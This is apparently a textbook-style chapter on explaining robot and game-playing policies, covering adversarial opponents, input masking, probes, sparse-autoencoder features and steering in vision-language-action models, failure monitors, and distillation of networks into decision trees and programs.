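A policy trained against opponents may also seem to have learned the game in a way people would recognise, because it has beaten many of them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated robots in two-player contests. The robots' policies had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then trained new opponents for 20 million steps to beat these fixed policies.

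In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the games. The new opponent won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find the cause, the researchers hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the new opponent 99 per cent of the time, but it lost 78 per cent of its games against a normal blocker, which was worse than before. Seeing the strange posture had therefore caused the falls. This explanation is good because the researchers tested it by changing what the policy observed, but it doesn't show which part of the posture mattered.

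Unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make the runner fall. An opponent that exerted no force and another that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of the games in this contest. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the runner's activations, the values that the units in its network take as it runs, and estimated how probable they would be against a normal opponent. The contorted opponent produced the least probable activations, but the random one's were only slightly more probable. An engineer could therefore use unusual activations to detect that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, but not to predict whether it is about to fall.

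The researchers then trained the runner against the contorted opponent, which went from winning 87 per cent of games to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against this opponent lost its ability to handle the normal one. Training against both largely avoided that, although the normal opponent still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. When the researchers trained fresh opponents against the improved runners, the new opponents won at least as often as the contorted one originally had, but by tripping the runner. The extra training seems to have made the runner less vulnerable to contortions while leaving it easy to beat in other ways.

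These failures show a weakness in any explanation based only on normal play. Suppose an engineer copies the runner into a decision tree that agrees with the network in 99 per cent of the states from ordinary games. A person reading the tree might reasonably predict that the runner will pass a blocker who is lying on the ground. The tree's high fidelity wouldn't support that prediction, because ordinary games contain hardly any such states. At the crosswalk, a pedestrian can change the camera image by crouching, lying down or waving her arms, though she can't alter individual pixels. An engineer measuring fidelity or simulatability could include states from games against trained opponents. The engineer would probably need more than one such opponent, because new opponents beat the retrained runners.

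## Explaining a network from its inputs, demonstrations and internal features

An engineer can study a trained controller without changing its weights. She can hide part of its input, such as a region of an image, which mainly helps to explain one action. She can also train copies of the controller on incomplete demonstrations to see which recordings its performance depends on. Recording and altering the network's activations while it runs gives her a starting point for explaining its computation.

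### Hiding parts of the input

Pan and colleagues (2020) developed *xGAIL* to explain policies trained with the adversarial imitation method GAIL. Their example was a policy that imitates taxi drivers looking for their next passenger and chooses a direction based on the surrounding traffic conditions. xGAIL explains the whole policy by searching for the conditions that most strongly favour a given direction, a technique called activation maximisation. It explains a single decision by repeatedly hiding random parts of the input and recording how the policy responds.

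In the usual form of this calculation, each part of the input stays visible with probability $p$, and $m_{n,i}$ is 1 if part $i$ is visible in trial $n$ and 0 if it is hidden. After $N$ trials, the importance of part $i$ for action $a$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_{n,i}\;\pi(a\mid s\odot m_n)$$

This is roughly the average probability of the action when part $i$ is visible. Suppose a car brakes only when it sees the brake lights of the car ahead, and $p$ is one half. The brake lights then score 1 for braking, and every other part of the image, including the pedestrian, scores 0.5. The map reveals the false cue even if pedestrians and brake lights always appeared together in the recordings, because the random masks can hide one without the other.

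Different policies can produce the same map. If a policy brakes when either the pedestrian or the brake lights are visible, those two areas each score 1 and the rest of the image scores 0.75. If it brakes only when both are visible, they each score 0.5 and the rest scores 0.25. The two areas score 0.25 higher than the rest in each case, so a heat map that shows only the contrast looks the same. Masked images also differ from anything in the training data, and the policy may react to the masks.

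Pan and colleagues present their results as knowledge about taxi drivers, including the factors a driver considers in a particular decision. But the maps describe the network, which may reproduce the drivers' choices without relying on the same factors.

### Leaving out parts of the demonstrations

*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies random masks to the training data instead. The method, R2RISE, removes a random selection of frames from the demonstrations, trains a new policy on the rest, and measures the total reward this policy earns. It repeats this many times. The importance of frame $j$ is

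$$I_j = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_{n,j}\;R(\pi_n)$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy trained in round $n$, $R$ is its reward, and $m_{n,j}$ is 1 if that round kept frame $j$. A frame scores highly if policies trained with it tend to do well. R2RISE needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with any imitation method. Zheng and colleagues report that it successfully picked out important frames.

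The drawback is that the method requires retraining the policy many times. Suppose half of the $N$ rounds keep a given frame and half drop it, and the rewards of the retrained policies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. To detect an effect of size $\delta$ at two standard errors, an engineer needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ rounds. If a frame changes the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation, that is 1,600 rounds, which take more than two months at an hour each. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so removing one may have no effect even if the moment they show is essential. For a VLA policy trained on thousands of hours of recordings, the method seems impractical unless the engineer masks large blocks of data.

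An importance score measures how much training data affects overall performance. An engineer may learn from it that the frames around the crosswalk are essential, but not whether the policy responds to the pedestrian or to the dashboard light.

### Probing the activations

A probe looks for a known fact in the network's activations. While the policy runs, the engineer records the activations $h$ of one layer and labels each moment with the fact, such as whether the robot's gripper is holding a cup. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label:

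$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The policy's weights stay fixed. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

VLA policies do well on this test. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes read object positions and actions from most layers of OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter policy, with over 90 per cent accuracy. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) studies how well linear functions can separate action-relevant features in several VLA designs.

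A successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information, or even that training put it there. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, on a physical robot that places a pot and its lid on a stove. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the probed fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. The median was 0.998 in the backbone, the part of the network that processes images and words, but an untrained copy of the policy still reached 0.87 because it received the same images and joint readings. In the action expert, the part that generates movements, the trained policy scored at least 0.997 and the untrained copy scored 0.51, close to guessing, so the probes' success there does reflect something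 the network learned.

Probes also find only the facts that someone thought to label. If the policy relies on a shadow beside the cup, probing for the cup will not reveal that reliance.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A more open-ended approach would be to examine each unit in a layer and work out what it responds to. This usually fails because of superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units but has to keep track of a pedestrian at the kerb, a red light, and brake lights ahead. It could use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

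$$u_1=(1,0),\qquad u_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad u_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The first unit's value is 1 for a pedestrian and −0.5 for either of the others, so it has no simple meaning. The arrangement works if the three things seldom occur together. If all three occur at full strength, the directions add to zero, and the layer's output is the same as for an empty street.

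A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. In slightly simplified notation, its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list of numbers $z$, one for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i z_i\,u_i$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, and each $u_i$ is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

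$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The penalty is needed because many different lists can reconstruct the same activations exactly. With the three directions above, a lone pedestrian gives $h=(1,0)$. The list $(1,0,0)$ reconstructs this exactly, but so does $(1.5,0.5,0.5)$, which wrongly includes a red light and brake lights. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the correct list and $2.5\lambda$ for the other, so training favours the correct one. Training needs no labels for pedestrians or anything else.

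Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Swann and colleagues keep only the 100 largest of 2,048 feature activations in π0.5's backbone. Ahmed and colleagues use the penalty instead, and set $\lambda$ so that about 50 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features are active at a time.

An autoencoder with a small reconstruction error may still lose information that the robot needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested this by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction while the policy ran. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68.0 per cent to zero. Even at layer 31, close to the output, the success rate was only 34.8 per cent. Another policy, π0.5, kept a success rate of at least 95 per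 cent at every layer tested. OpenVLA chooses each action from a limited set of values, and the researchers think that small errors at early layers shift these choices and add up as the robot moves. Features from a layer where success falls this far may still be informative, but they leave out information the policy needs to act successfully.

### Naming a feature and clamping it

After training, a feature is an unnamed direction in the network's activation space, identified only by a number. An engineer who calls it the "grasping feature" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the feature is active when the robot is grasping, that the policy uses it to choose actions, or that knowing about it helps a person understand the policy better.

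Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and finding what those moments have in common. If the robot is closing its gripper in all of them, they name the feature after that movement. The name is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and it can be wrong for recordings that nobody inspected.

To test whether the policy acts through a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. They can clamp the feature, which means setting it to a chosen value while the robot runs, or add the feature's direction to the activations. They call this steering when they aim to alter the behaviour in a particular way. If a feature drives grasping, suppressing it should prevent grasps and amplifying it should cause them, while equally large changes along other directions should not have these effects.

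Swann and colleagues found two features in π0.5 that clearly affected the robot's behavior on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and tested each on three tasks. One feature was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When the researchers added its direction throughout a run, the robot approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. The other feature was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Amplifying it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run the robot pushed the basket out of the way. They also report that many features with clear activity patterns had little or no predictable effect when amplified, so a feature can closely track an event without letting an engineer control it.

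### The dispute over memorised features

The dispute is about how much of what a VLA policy has learned is general. A feature that is active during grasps in many rooms, which Swann and colleagues call general, could help explain how the policy will behave in a new room. A feature that is active only in a particular office, which they call memorised, mostly describes the training data. Memorised features can still be interpretable. The team could match 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to an identifiable event or visual state.

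To classify thousands of features, they computed four statistics for each one: the share of recorded runs in which it was ever active, how many times per run it switched on, how strongly it activated, and how long it stayed on. They labelled 30 features by hand, half of them as general, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the four statistics. The table gives totals over several layers for versions of the policies trained further on LIBERO or DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms.

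| Policy and data | Features classified | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

Ahmed and colleagues summarise this as at most one feature in ten, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. The first figure should be slightly over one in ten. The OpenVLA figure also has a problem because, according to the paper's appendix, the policy was trained further on one set of LIBERO tasks but the activations were recorded on another.

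The statistics also miss some features that are general by any ordinary standard, as Swann and colleagues point out. One LIBERO feature is active at the start of runs, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the scene or task. It appears in 73 per cent of runs, but only once in each. The published coefficients for LIBERO show why it fails:

$$-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell$$

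Here $o$ is the number of times the feature switches on per run, $c$ is the share of runs in which it switches on, $a$ is its strength and $\ell$ is its relative duration. For the home-position feature, the sum is about −1.02, which gives a 27 per cent probability that the feature is general. If it switched on twice per run, the probability would be 70 per cent. A feature that switched on exactly once in every run would still get less than 40 per cent, unless it was far stronger than this one. The classifier therefore counts repeated activity as generality. On DROID, it also rejected a feature that was active during grasps of metal, glass, paper and plastic lids, mainly because few recordings involve lids.

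The comparison between datasets is probably more reliable than the absolute shares, and Swann and colleagues emphasise it. The share of general features was higher for DROID, which covers far more tasks and scenes than LIBERO. That fits the idea that training on a small, repetitive dataset makes a policy more likely to memorise. But each dataset had its own classifier, which could explain part of the difference.

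Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low shares result from how the features were extracted and named. A VLA policy processes each camera image as hundreds of patches, or tokens, alongside tokens for the words of the instruction. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector per time step before training the autoencoder. Averaging could easily erase a detail present in only a few patches or at a single word. Ahmed and colleagues also object that a person named each feature by inspecting the runs in which it was active, and nobody tested the names on other runs.

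Swann and colleagues had practical reasons for averaging, since storing every token for a single layer across their 2,000 DROID runs would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. When they tried keeping the word tokens separate, they found the resulting features less interpretable, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of generality. This trial doesn't settle the question, because they still averaged all the patches of each camera image. According to Jin and colleagues, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that processing tokens separately is essential for preserving the policy's actions. That is a reason to avoid averaging, but preserving the actions doesn't show that the features are general.

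### Names that hold on unseen runs

Ahmed and colleagues train an autoencoder on every token separately and replace the person who chooses names with a fixed rule. Before examining any features, they write a list of concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the arm will move down next". The simulator records when each one is true. For each feature, they then compute two numbers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{times the feature is active and the concept is true}}{\text{times the feature is active}}$$

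$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{times the feature is active and the concept is true}}{\text{times the concept is true}}$$

A concept can become the feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05, and the feature is active at least 50 times. The test is run at several thresholds for what counts as active. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name holds if it passes the same test on new runs, and if the feature is active in at least five of those runs with no more than half of its activity in any single run. For OpenVLA, the new runs included unfamiliar starting arrangements and a task absent from the autoencoder's training data.

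For every policy the team studied, some of the names given to features proved valid. On OpenVLA, individual neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy yielded no valid names. On π0.5, the autoencoder yielded between 42 and 53 named concepts per simulated task, compared with 13 to 16 for the raw activations, though the team tested these names only on new arrangements of familiar tasks. These results are good evidence that some features are consistently associated with a recognisable event.

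Ahmed and colleagues found a few dozen well-tested features in each dictionary, but this doesn't refute the claim that most of the others are memorised. For each set of OpenVLA tasks, between 28 and 59 names held in unfamiliar starting arrangements. That is at most 0.4 per cent of the 16,384 features, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classified as general. The two percentages measure different things, since a feature may be general without matching any concept on the list. The recall threshold is also low. A feature named "bowl grasped" can be inactive in 95 per cent of the moments when the bowl is grasped, so an engineer can infer little from its inactivity.

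Neither paper contains the experiment that would separate the two explanations. It would require training one autoencoder on averaged tokens and another on separate tokens, using the same recordings from the same layer, then applying both the classifier and the naming rule to each. Ahmed and colleagues changed the treatment of tokens, the number of features and the naming method all at once, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four statistics to compare types of robot policy, but trains a new classifier on its own hand-checked features. This shows that other researchers find the statistics useful but doesn't settle the dispute. The names that hold on unseen runs and the clamping results below come from a single team and need independent replication.

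### Does the policy act through the named features?

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features of OpenVLA at 1.5 times their highest recorded value and measured how often the robot moved in the named direction. They tested fourteen concepts, which were seven movements counted separately for three sets of tasks. For twelve of the fourteen, clamping a single feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. After 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Other features clamped to the same multiple, and random directions of the same size, never raised the share by more than 0.08. For the remaining two concepts, both downward movements, clamping raised the share from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54.

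These controls make it hard to attribute the effect to disruption alone. The autoencoder's features also worked about as well as directions that the researchers had fitted to the labels. But the tests used only six to eight starting arrangements for each set of tasks, and some of the clamped features had not passed the naming test, because the researchers used the best available feature when none had passed for a movement.

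In π0.5, amplifying the feature named for movement along the positive x axis drove the arm in the opposite direction, even though the feature was active when the robot was about to move in the positive direction, with a precision of at least 0.9. Clamping it reduced the share of steps in the positive direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. The features that did push the arm in the positive direction carried the negative label, with a precision too low for them to be named. Clamping one of them raised the share to 1.00, but the robot then failed every task.

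Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to the network itself. The gradient of the action gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the movement. Every direction that predicted the movement, including those from ordinary probes, pointed slightly against this gradient. The researchers conclude that the names are correct and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in this unusual way. That is reasonable if a name means only that a feature is active when a movement is coming. But an engineer who tried to stop a dangerous movement by suppressing the feature named after it could make the movement stronger.

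### Features chosen by events

Jin and colleagues choose features without starting from a list of named concepts. They record the path of the robot's hand and reduce it to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the original path. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. Software groups similar moments using the camera images, the robot's state and the progress of the run, then ranks features by how consistently their activity spikes or changes level at these events. The procedure is automatic, but it will miss events that don't alter the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

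To test the ranking, the team set one feature at a time to zero and left the rest of the layer unchanged. On layer 31 of OpenVLA, zeroing one of the five highest-ranked features reduced success from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent on average, while zeroing a randomly chosen feature had no noticeable effect. Zeroing a feature chosen for its high average activity reduced success by less than five points. A feature's timing was therefore a better guide to its importance than its average activity.

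π0.5 gave a different picture. Zeroing a single feature in the backbone hardly changed the success rate, whichever ranking the team used. In the action expert, almost any highly ranked feature reduced it from 96.4 per cent to near zero. That shows that the policy depends on these features, but a robot that fails at everything gives little indication of what a particular feature does.

Further tests suggest that the important features aren't specific to the events used to select them. Suppressing features chosen from an event in one task also reduced success on another. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other, while π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9. These features may contribute to movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and releasing, which would make the features hard to name precisely.

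Jin and colleagues also compared one autoencoder feature per task with other directions, using changes of the same size. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0 to 77.0 per cent with the autoencoder feature and to 79.5 per cent with a principal component, a direction of large variance that standard statistics can find. The uncertainty ranges for these two results overlap. A random direction lowered success to 89.0 per cent. In a similar test on OpenVLA, none of the changes had a clear effect. The autoencoder may still give features that are easier to name, but these results don't show that it is much better at finding directions that matter to the policy.

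The features also depend somewhat on the autoencoder's random start. When the team trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different starts, at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched between any pair. Ahmed and colleagues found that 81 to 83 per cent of OpenVLA's named features recurred in a second autoencoder. The tests used different layers and selection rules, so the results don't directly conflict, but a list of important features from one autoencoder may not be the only one the network supports.

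Smaller changes were more informative than setting features to zero. Amplifying one feature of π0.5's action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average. This feature came from a random sample, not from the ranking. A ranked feature added 7.2 centimetres on another task. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second, so success rates alone would not have shown either effect.

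### Steering with words in the network's vocabulary

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer VLA policies without training an autoencoder. They use the fact that the feed-forward part of each transformer block adds up fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ measures how active neuron $i$ is for input $x$, and the neuron's vector $w_i$ is the same for every input. Because a VLA policy is built from a language model, each vector can be compared with the words in the model's vocabulary. If a vector most closely matches words such as "quick" and "rapid", the researchers put its neuron into a "fast" group. To steer the robot, they set all the neurons in a group to the same value. Unlike autoencoders, this method needs no additional robot data, but a single neuron may still mix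 several meanings because of superposition.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, activating "fast" groups in OpenVLA moved the robot's hand 27.73 per cent further on average than activating "slow" groups. The difference was statistically significant in all ten comparisons, although effect sizes ranged from about zero to large. A group related to "up" had the strongest average effect when the researchers activated it throughout the network, and hardly any when they activated it only in the early layers. These results suggest that some of the meaning learned from text still influences movement. The researchers also applied the method to a physical robot arm.

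Jin and colleagues tried the method on a different robot, using a version of π0.5 that had learned to approach red or yellow chips. Activating neurons associated with one colour did not consistently move the arm towards that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The test covered only colours, with just ten runs per condition, so it doesn't contradict the findings on speed and height, but it does show that a neuron's closest words can be a poor guide to its effect in another policy.

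### Detecting failures and explaining them

Features can be used to warn of failure even if nobody fully understands them. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that some features are selectively associated with a type of failure it calls state hallucination, and others with success. Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to build a monitor that raises an alarm during a run. It tracks whether each feature is active, how often it has been active over three periods of different lengths, and how often it switches on and off. A simple model, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these numbers into a failure score.

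For π0.5, the researchers displaced and rotated objects in four simulated tasks until about 30 per cent of attempts failed. On 77 new failures and 88 successes, the feature monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activations. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the two are tied on this measure. The feature monitor caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of successes, compared with 95 and 6 per cent for the full-activation monitor, but each difference comes from only two or three runs. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the full-activation monitor.

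Restricting the monitor to named features therefore did not reduce its accuracy on these tasks. This result doesn't test whether the names are accurate, because the alarm would be the same if every feature had a random label. On the physical robot, the monitor scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on stacking cups, and the monitor with full activations did about as well, at 0.74 and 0.61. With so few attempts, none of these scores is clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak scores mainly to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little of each failure to detect.

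The names come in when the monitor explains an alarm. If the score is a weighted sum of the tracked numbers $z_j$, with weights $w_j$, it divides exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j-\bar{z}_j)$$

The bars mark averages over successful runs. Adding the contributions for each concept shows which concepts triggered the alarm. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper was active before the feature for being near the bowl, the monitor can report that the policy closed the gripper too early. A language model then turns the record into a sentence. The score divides exactly into these contributions only when it is linear, but the AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5 came from a version based on decision trees.

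The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. The language model identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16. On π0.5 in simulation, the model was right for about a third of the detected failures. Its sentences mostly matched the record of active features, with 85 to 89 per cent of its answers correct on OpenVLA. It therefore summarised the record fairly faithfully, but the record often lacked the information needed to distinguish the failures. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover all the stages of a task.

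The experiments give good evidence that some features are active when a named event occurs, and that some affect OpenVLA's actions. They give hardly any evidence that the features help people understand the policies better. Swann, Ahmed, Jin and their colleagues report no experiment in which people used the features to predict what a robot would do. A suitable test would show participants which named features are active and ask them to predict the robot's next movement, and then what would happen if one of the features became stronger. A control group would see only the video. On π0.5, a participant who trusted the names could predict the next movement correctly but expect the opposite of the real effect when a feature is strengthened.

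## Copying a network into a decision tree or a program

Distillation means training a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short program, to copy a network. The network serves as the expert and the simpler model as the learner. DAgger works well here because the network can label any number of unusual situations. If the copy is small enough, a person can read all of it, which nobody can do with a modern network's weights or its thousands of internal features.

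### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a distillation method called VIPER. They wanted controllers whose safety a computer could prove, which is usually very slow or infeasible for networks but practical for trees. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. The current policy controls the system while the program records the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
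2. The network supplies the action it would take in each recorded state, and the program adds these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. The program draws a training set from the whole collection, picking a state more often if a wrong action there could cost more.
4. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. Recording and labelling come from DAgger, and the weighting is new. The weight of a state $s$ is

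$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total future reward if the system takes action $a$ and then follows the network, and $V(s)$ is the same estimate for following the network from the start. Suppose braking at the crosswalk has a value of 10 and driving on has a value of −990. The weight is then 1,000. On an empty road, where the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9, the weight is 1, so a crosswalk state is a thousand times as likely to enter the training set. The copy that never brakes, despite its fidelity of 98 per cent, would do very badly on this set.

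In the Atari game Pong, VIPER copied a network that played from screen images into a tree that used a few numbers describing the movement of the ball and paddle. The tree achieved the maximum score of 21 with 769 nodes, while a tree trained by DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the VIPER tree needed 127 nodes and the DAgger tree needed 3,459. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to settings with several agents.

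Weighted trees may not always have this size advantage. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes scored about equally in Pong. They suggest the network's value estimates may have been poor. They also used a different kind of tree and limited its size differently.

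The evidence is stronger for letting the copy control the system during training. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) fitted a tree once to the recorded actions of their best controller for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree scored 66.3 out of 500. In another version of the task, a VIPER tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps. Kohler and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 simple copies of networks and found that plain cloning produced them less efficiently than DAgger on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

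### Programs that stay close to a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copy a network into a short program. An engineer first writes a sketch, a template that fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. For a simulated racing car, their sketch allowed if-then conditions on the sensor readings, each leading to a PID controller. This is a standard engineering formula that corrects the error $e$ between a target and a measurement:

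$$u_t = c_1 e_t + c_2\sum_{i=t-4}^{t} e_i + c_3\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The terms respond to the current error, the sum of the last five errors and the latest change. The search has to find the conditions, the targets and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$.

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because the reward can change erratically from one program to the next. Verma and colleagues therefore search for a program $p$ that acts like a trained network $\pi$, by minimising

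$$d(p) = \sum_{h\in H}\lVert p(h)-\pi(h)\rVert$$

where $H$ is a set of recorded sensor histories. In each round, the search tries programs similar in form to the current one, tunes their constants and keeps the program closest to the network. That program then drives a lap, and the search adds the new histories to $H$ with the network's actions as labels. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

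One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using only two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position across the track and the engine speed. The target engine speed is 0.44 in the simulator's units when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The three constants are the same in both cases. A reader can summarise the whole program as running the engine slightly faster in the middle of the track.

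The programs were slower than the networks they copied:

| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network's help | 2:07.09 | none within 12 hours |

On the easier track, the if-then conditions saved only 0.04 seconds. The search found no program that could finish a lap when it ran without the sketch, or when it used histories from the network's laps but not from the program's own.

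The program also steered more smoothly than the network. On the easier track, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. When Verma and colleagues tested the controllers on four tracks not used in training, the program finished all four, while the network crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. They attribute the smoother driving and better transfer to the limits that the sketch imposes.

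### Agreement over a whole run

Developers often report a copy's fidelity per step, which can make the copy seem closer to the network than it is over a whole run. Suppose a tree chooses the same action as the network in 95 per cent of steps. A ten-second approach to the crosswalk with ten decisions a second has 100 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that the tree agrees with the network throughout is

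$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

so only about 0.6 per cent of runs contain no disagreement, and the average run contains five. To agree throughout half of the runs, the tree would need a fidelity of 99.3 per cent. For a robot that carries out 50 actions a second, 100 steps last only two seconds.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If the tree is wrong about wet roads, its errors will cluster in runs on wet roads. At one extreme, a tree with 95 per cent fidelity disagrees with the network at every step of 5 per cent of runs and never in the others. At the other, it disagrees at exactly five steps of every 100-step run, so no run matches completely. The per-step figure is the same in both cases, so an engineer should also count the runs that match from beginning to end. These figures apply when the network drives and the tree only predicts its actions. When the tree drives, its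 errors can also compound.

Whether the disagreements matter depends on where they happen and what the copy is for. If the tree brakes a tenth of a second later than the network while the pedestrian is still far away, the car will probably still stop safely. But if the tree keeps driving after the pedestrian has stepped into the road, that single disagreement is enough to cause a collision.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which, of two copies, the one that agrees more with the best policy earns less reward. A corridor has a large reward at its right end and a slightly larger one that can be reached only by turning off near the left end. The best policy goes left and takes the turn. A copy that always goes left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the turn, but it misses the turn and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and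 earns nearly the full reward.

The copy that goes right is the better controller, but it would be a terrible explanation of the original policy, because a reader would expect the policy to head for the wrong end. The copy that goes left predicts single actions better, but a reader would still expect the policy to miss its goal. VIPER's weights would help here because they make the turning count for more, but they also make a tree less reliable in states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward. For example, a tree built to preserve reward may leave out a car's slight weaving on an empty road, so it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know why the car weaves.

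### Replacing the network or explaining it

An engineer can use a copy to replace the network or to explain it. If a decision tree replaces the network and controls the car, the tests on the path to each action fully explain why the car took it. The network then matters only as a source of training data, and it doesn't matter how closely the tree matches the network. If the network stays in control, each statement in the tree is a hypothesis about the network that the engineer still has to test.

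Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both achieved the maximum reward in 50 test games. The researchers then used a program that checks logical formulas and found a flaw in the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this flaw, so the tree did not accurately show how the network behaved in those cases. After the researchers added one test at the top of the tree, the program proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

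The proof is valuable if the tree plays the game, but it doesn't apply to the network. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether the network had other flaws. Anyone who read the original tree as an explanation of the network would have expected the network to fail in a way it didn't. The racing programs would similarly lead a reader to expect the network to steer gently and finish the unfamiliar tracks, but it steered abruptly and crashed.

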